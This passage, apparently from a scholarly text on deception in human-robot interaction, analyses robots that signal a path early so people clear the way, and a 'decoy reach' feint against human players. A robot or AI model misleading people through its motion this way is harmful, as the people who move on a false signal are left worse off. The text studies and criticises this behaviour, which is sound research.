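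A robot can commit to one side of a corridor without misleading people if it shows only which side it prefers. It misleads them if it also looks as though it won't stop, because a robot that is safe to have in a corridor will stop for someone who stands still.

If a robot signals a move before it has decided, people may become 97% confident that it will make that move when the real chance is 70%, as in the earlier example. Signaling early may be tempting because people start clearing the way while the robot can still do something else. If it does, the people who moved are left worse off. The robot can avoid this by moving neutrally until it has decided, or by committing to whatever it signals. Cathcart and colleagues' robot does something close to the second when it picks a side, at random if necessary, and keeps to it.

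The decoy reach is misleading under every account of deception described here when the person and the robot are sharing a task. In a game, the accounts disagree. Isaac and Bridewell regard a polite evasion about a friend's poem as normal conversation, because people don't expect strict truth in that situation. By the same reasoning, a feint that the rules allow may not violate any expectation, and so may not count as deception under Danaher's definition. Sharkey and Sharkey could still call it deception, since the player ends up with a false belief, but they accept that some deceptions are harmless fun. The players who competed with the robot for a bottle are a borderline case, because they knew they were opponents but had reason to expect predictable motion after the robot moved predictably in both practice rounds.
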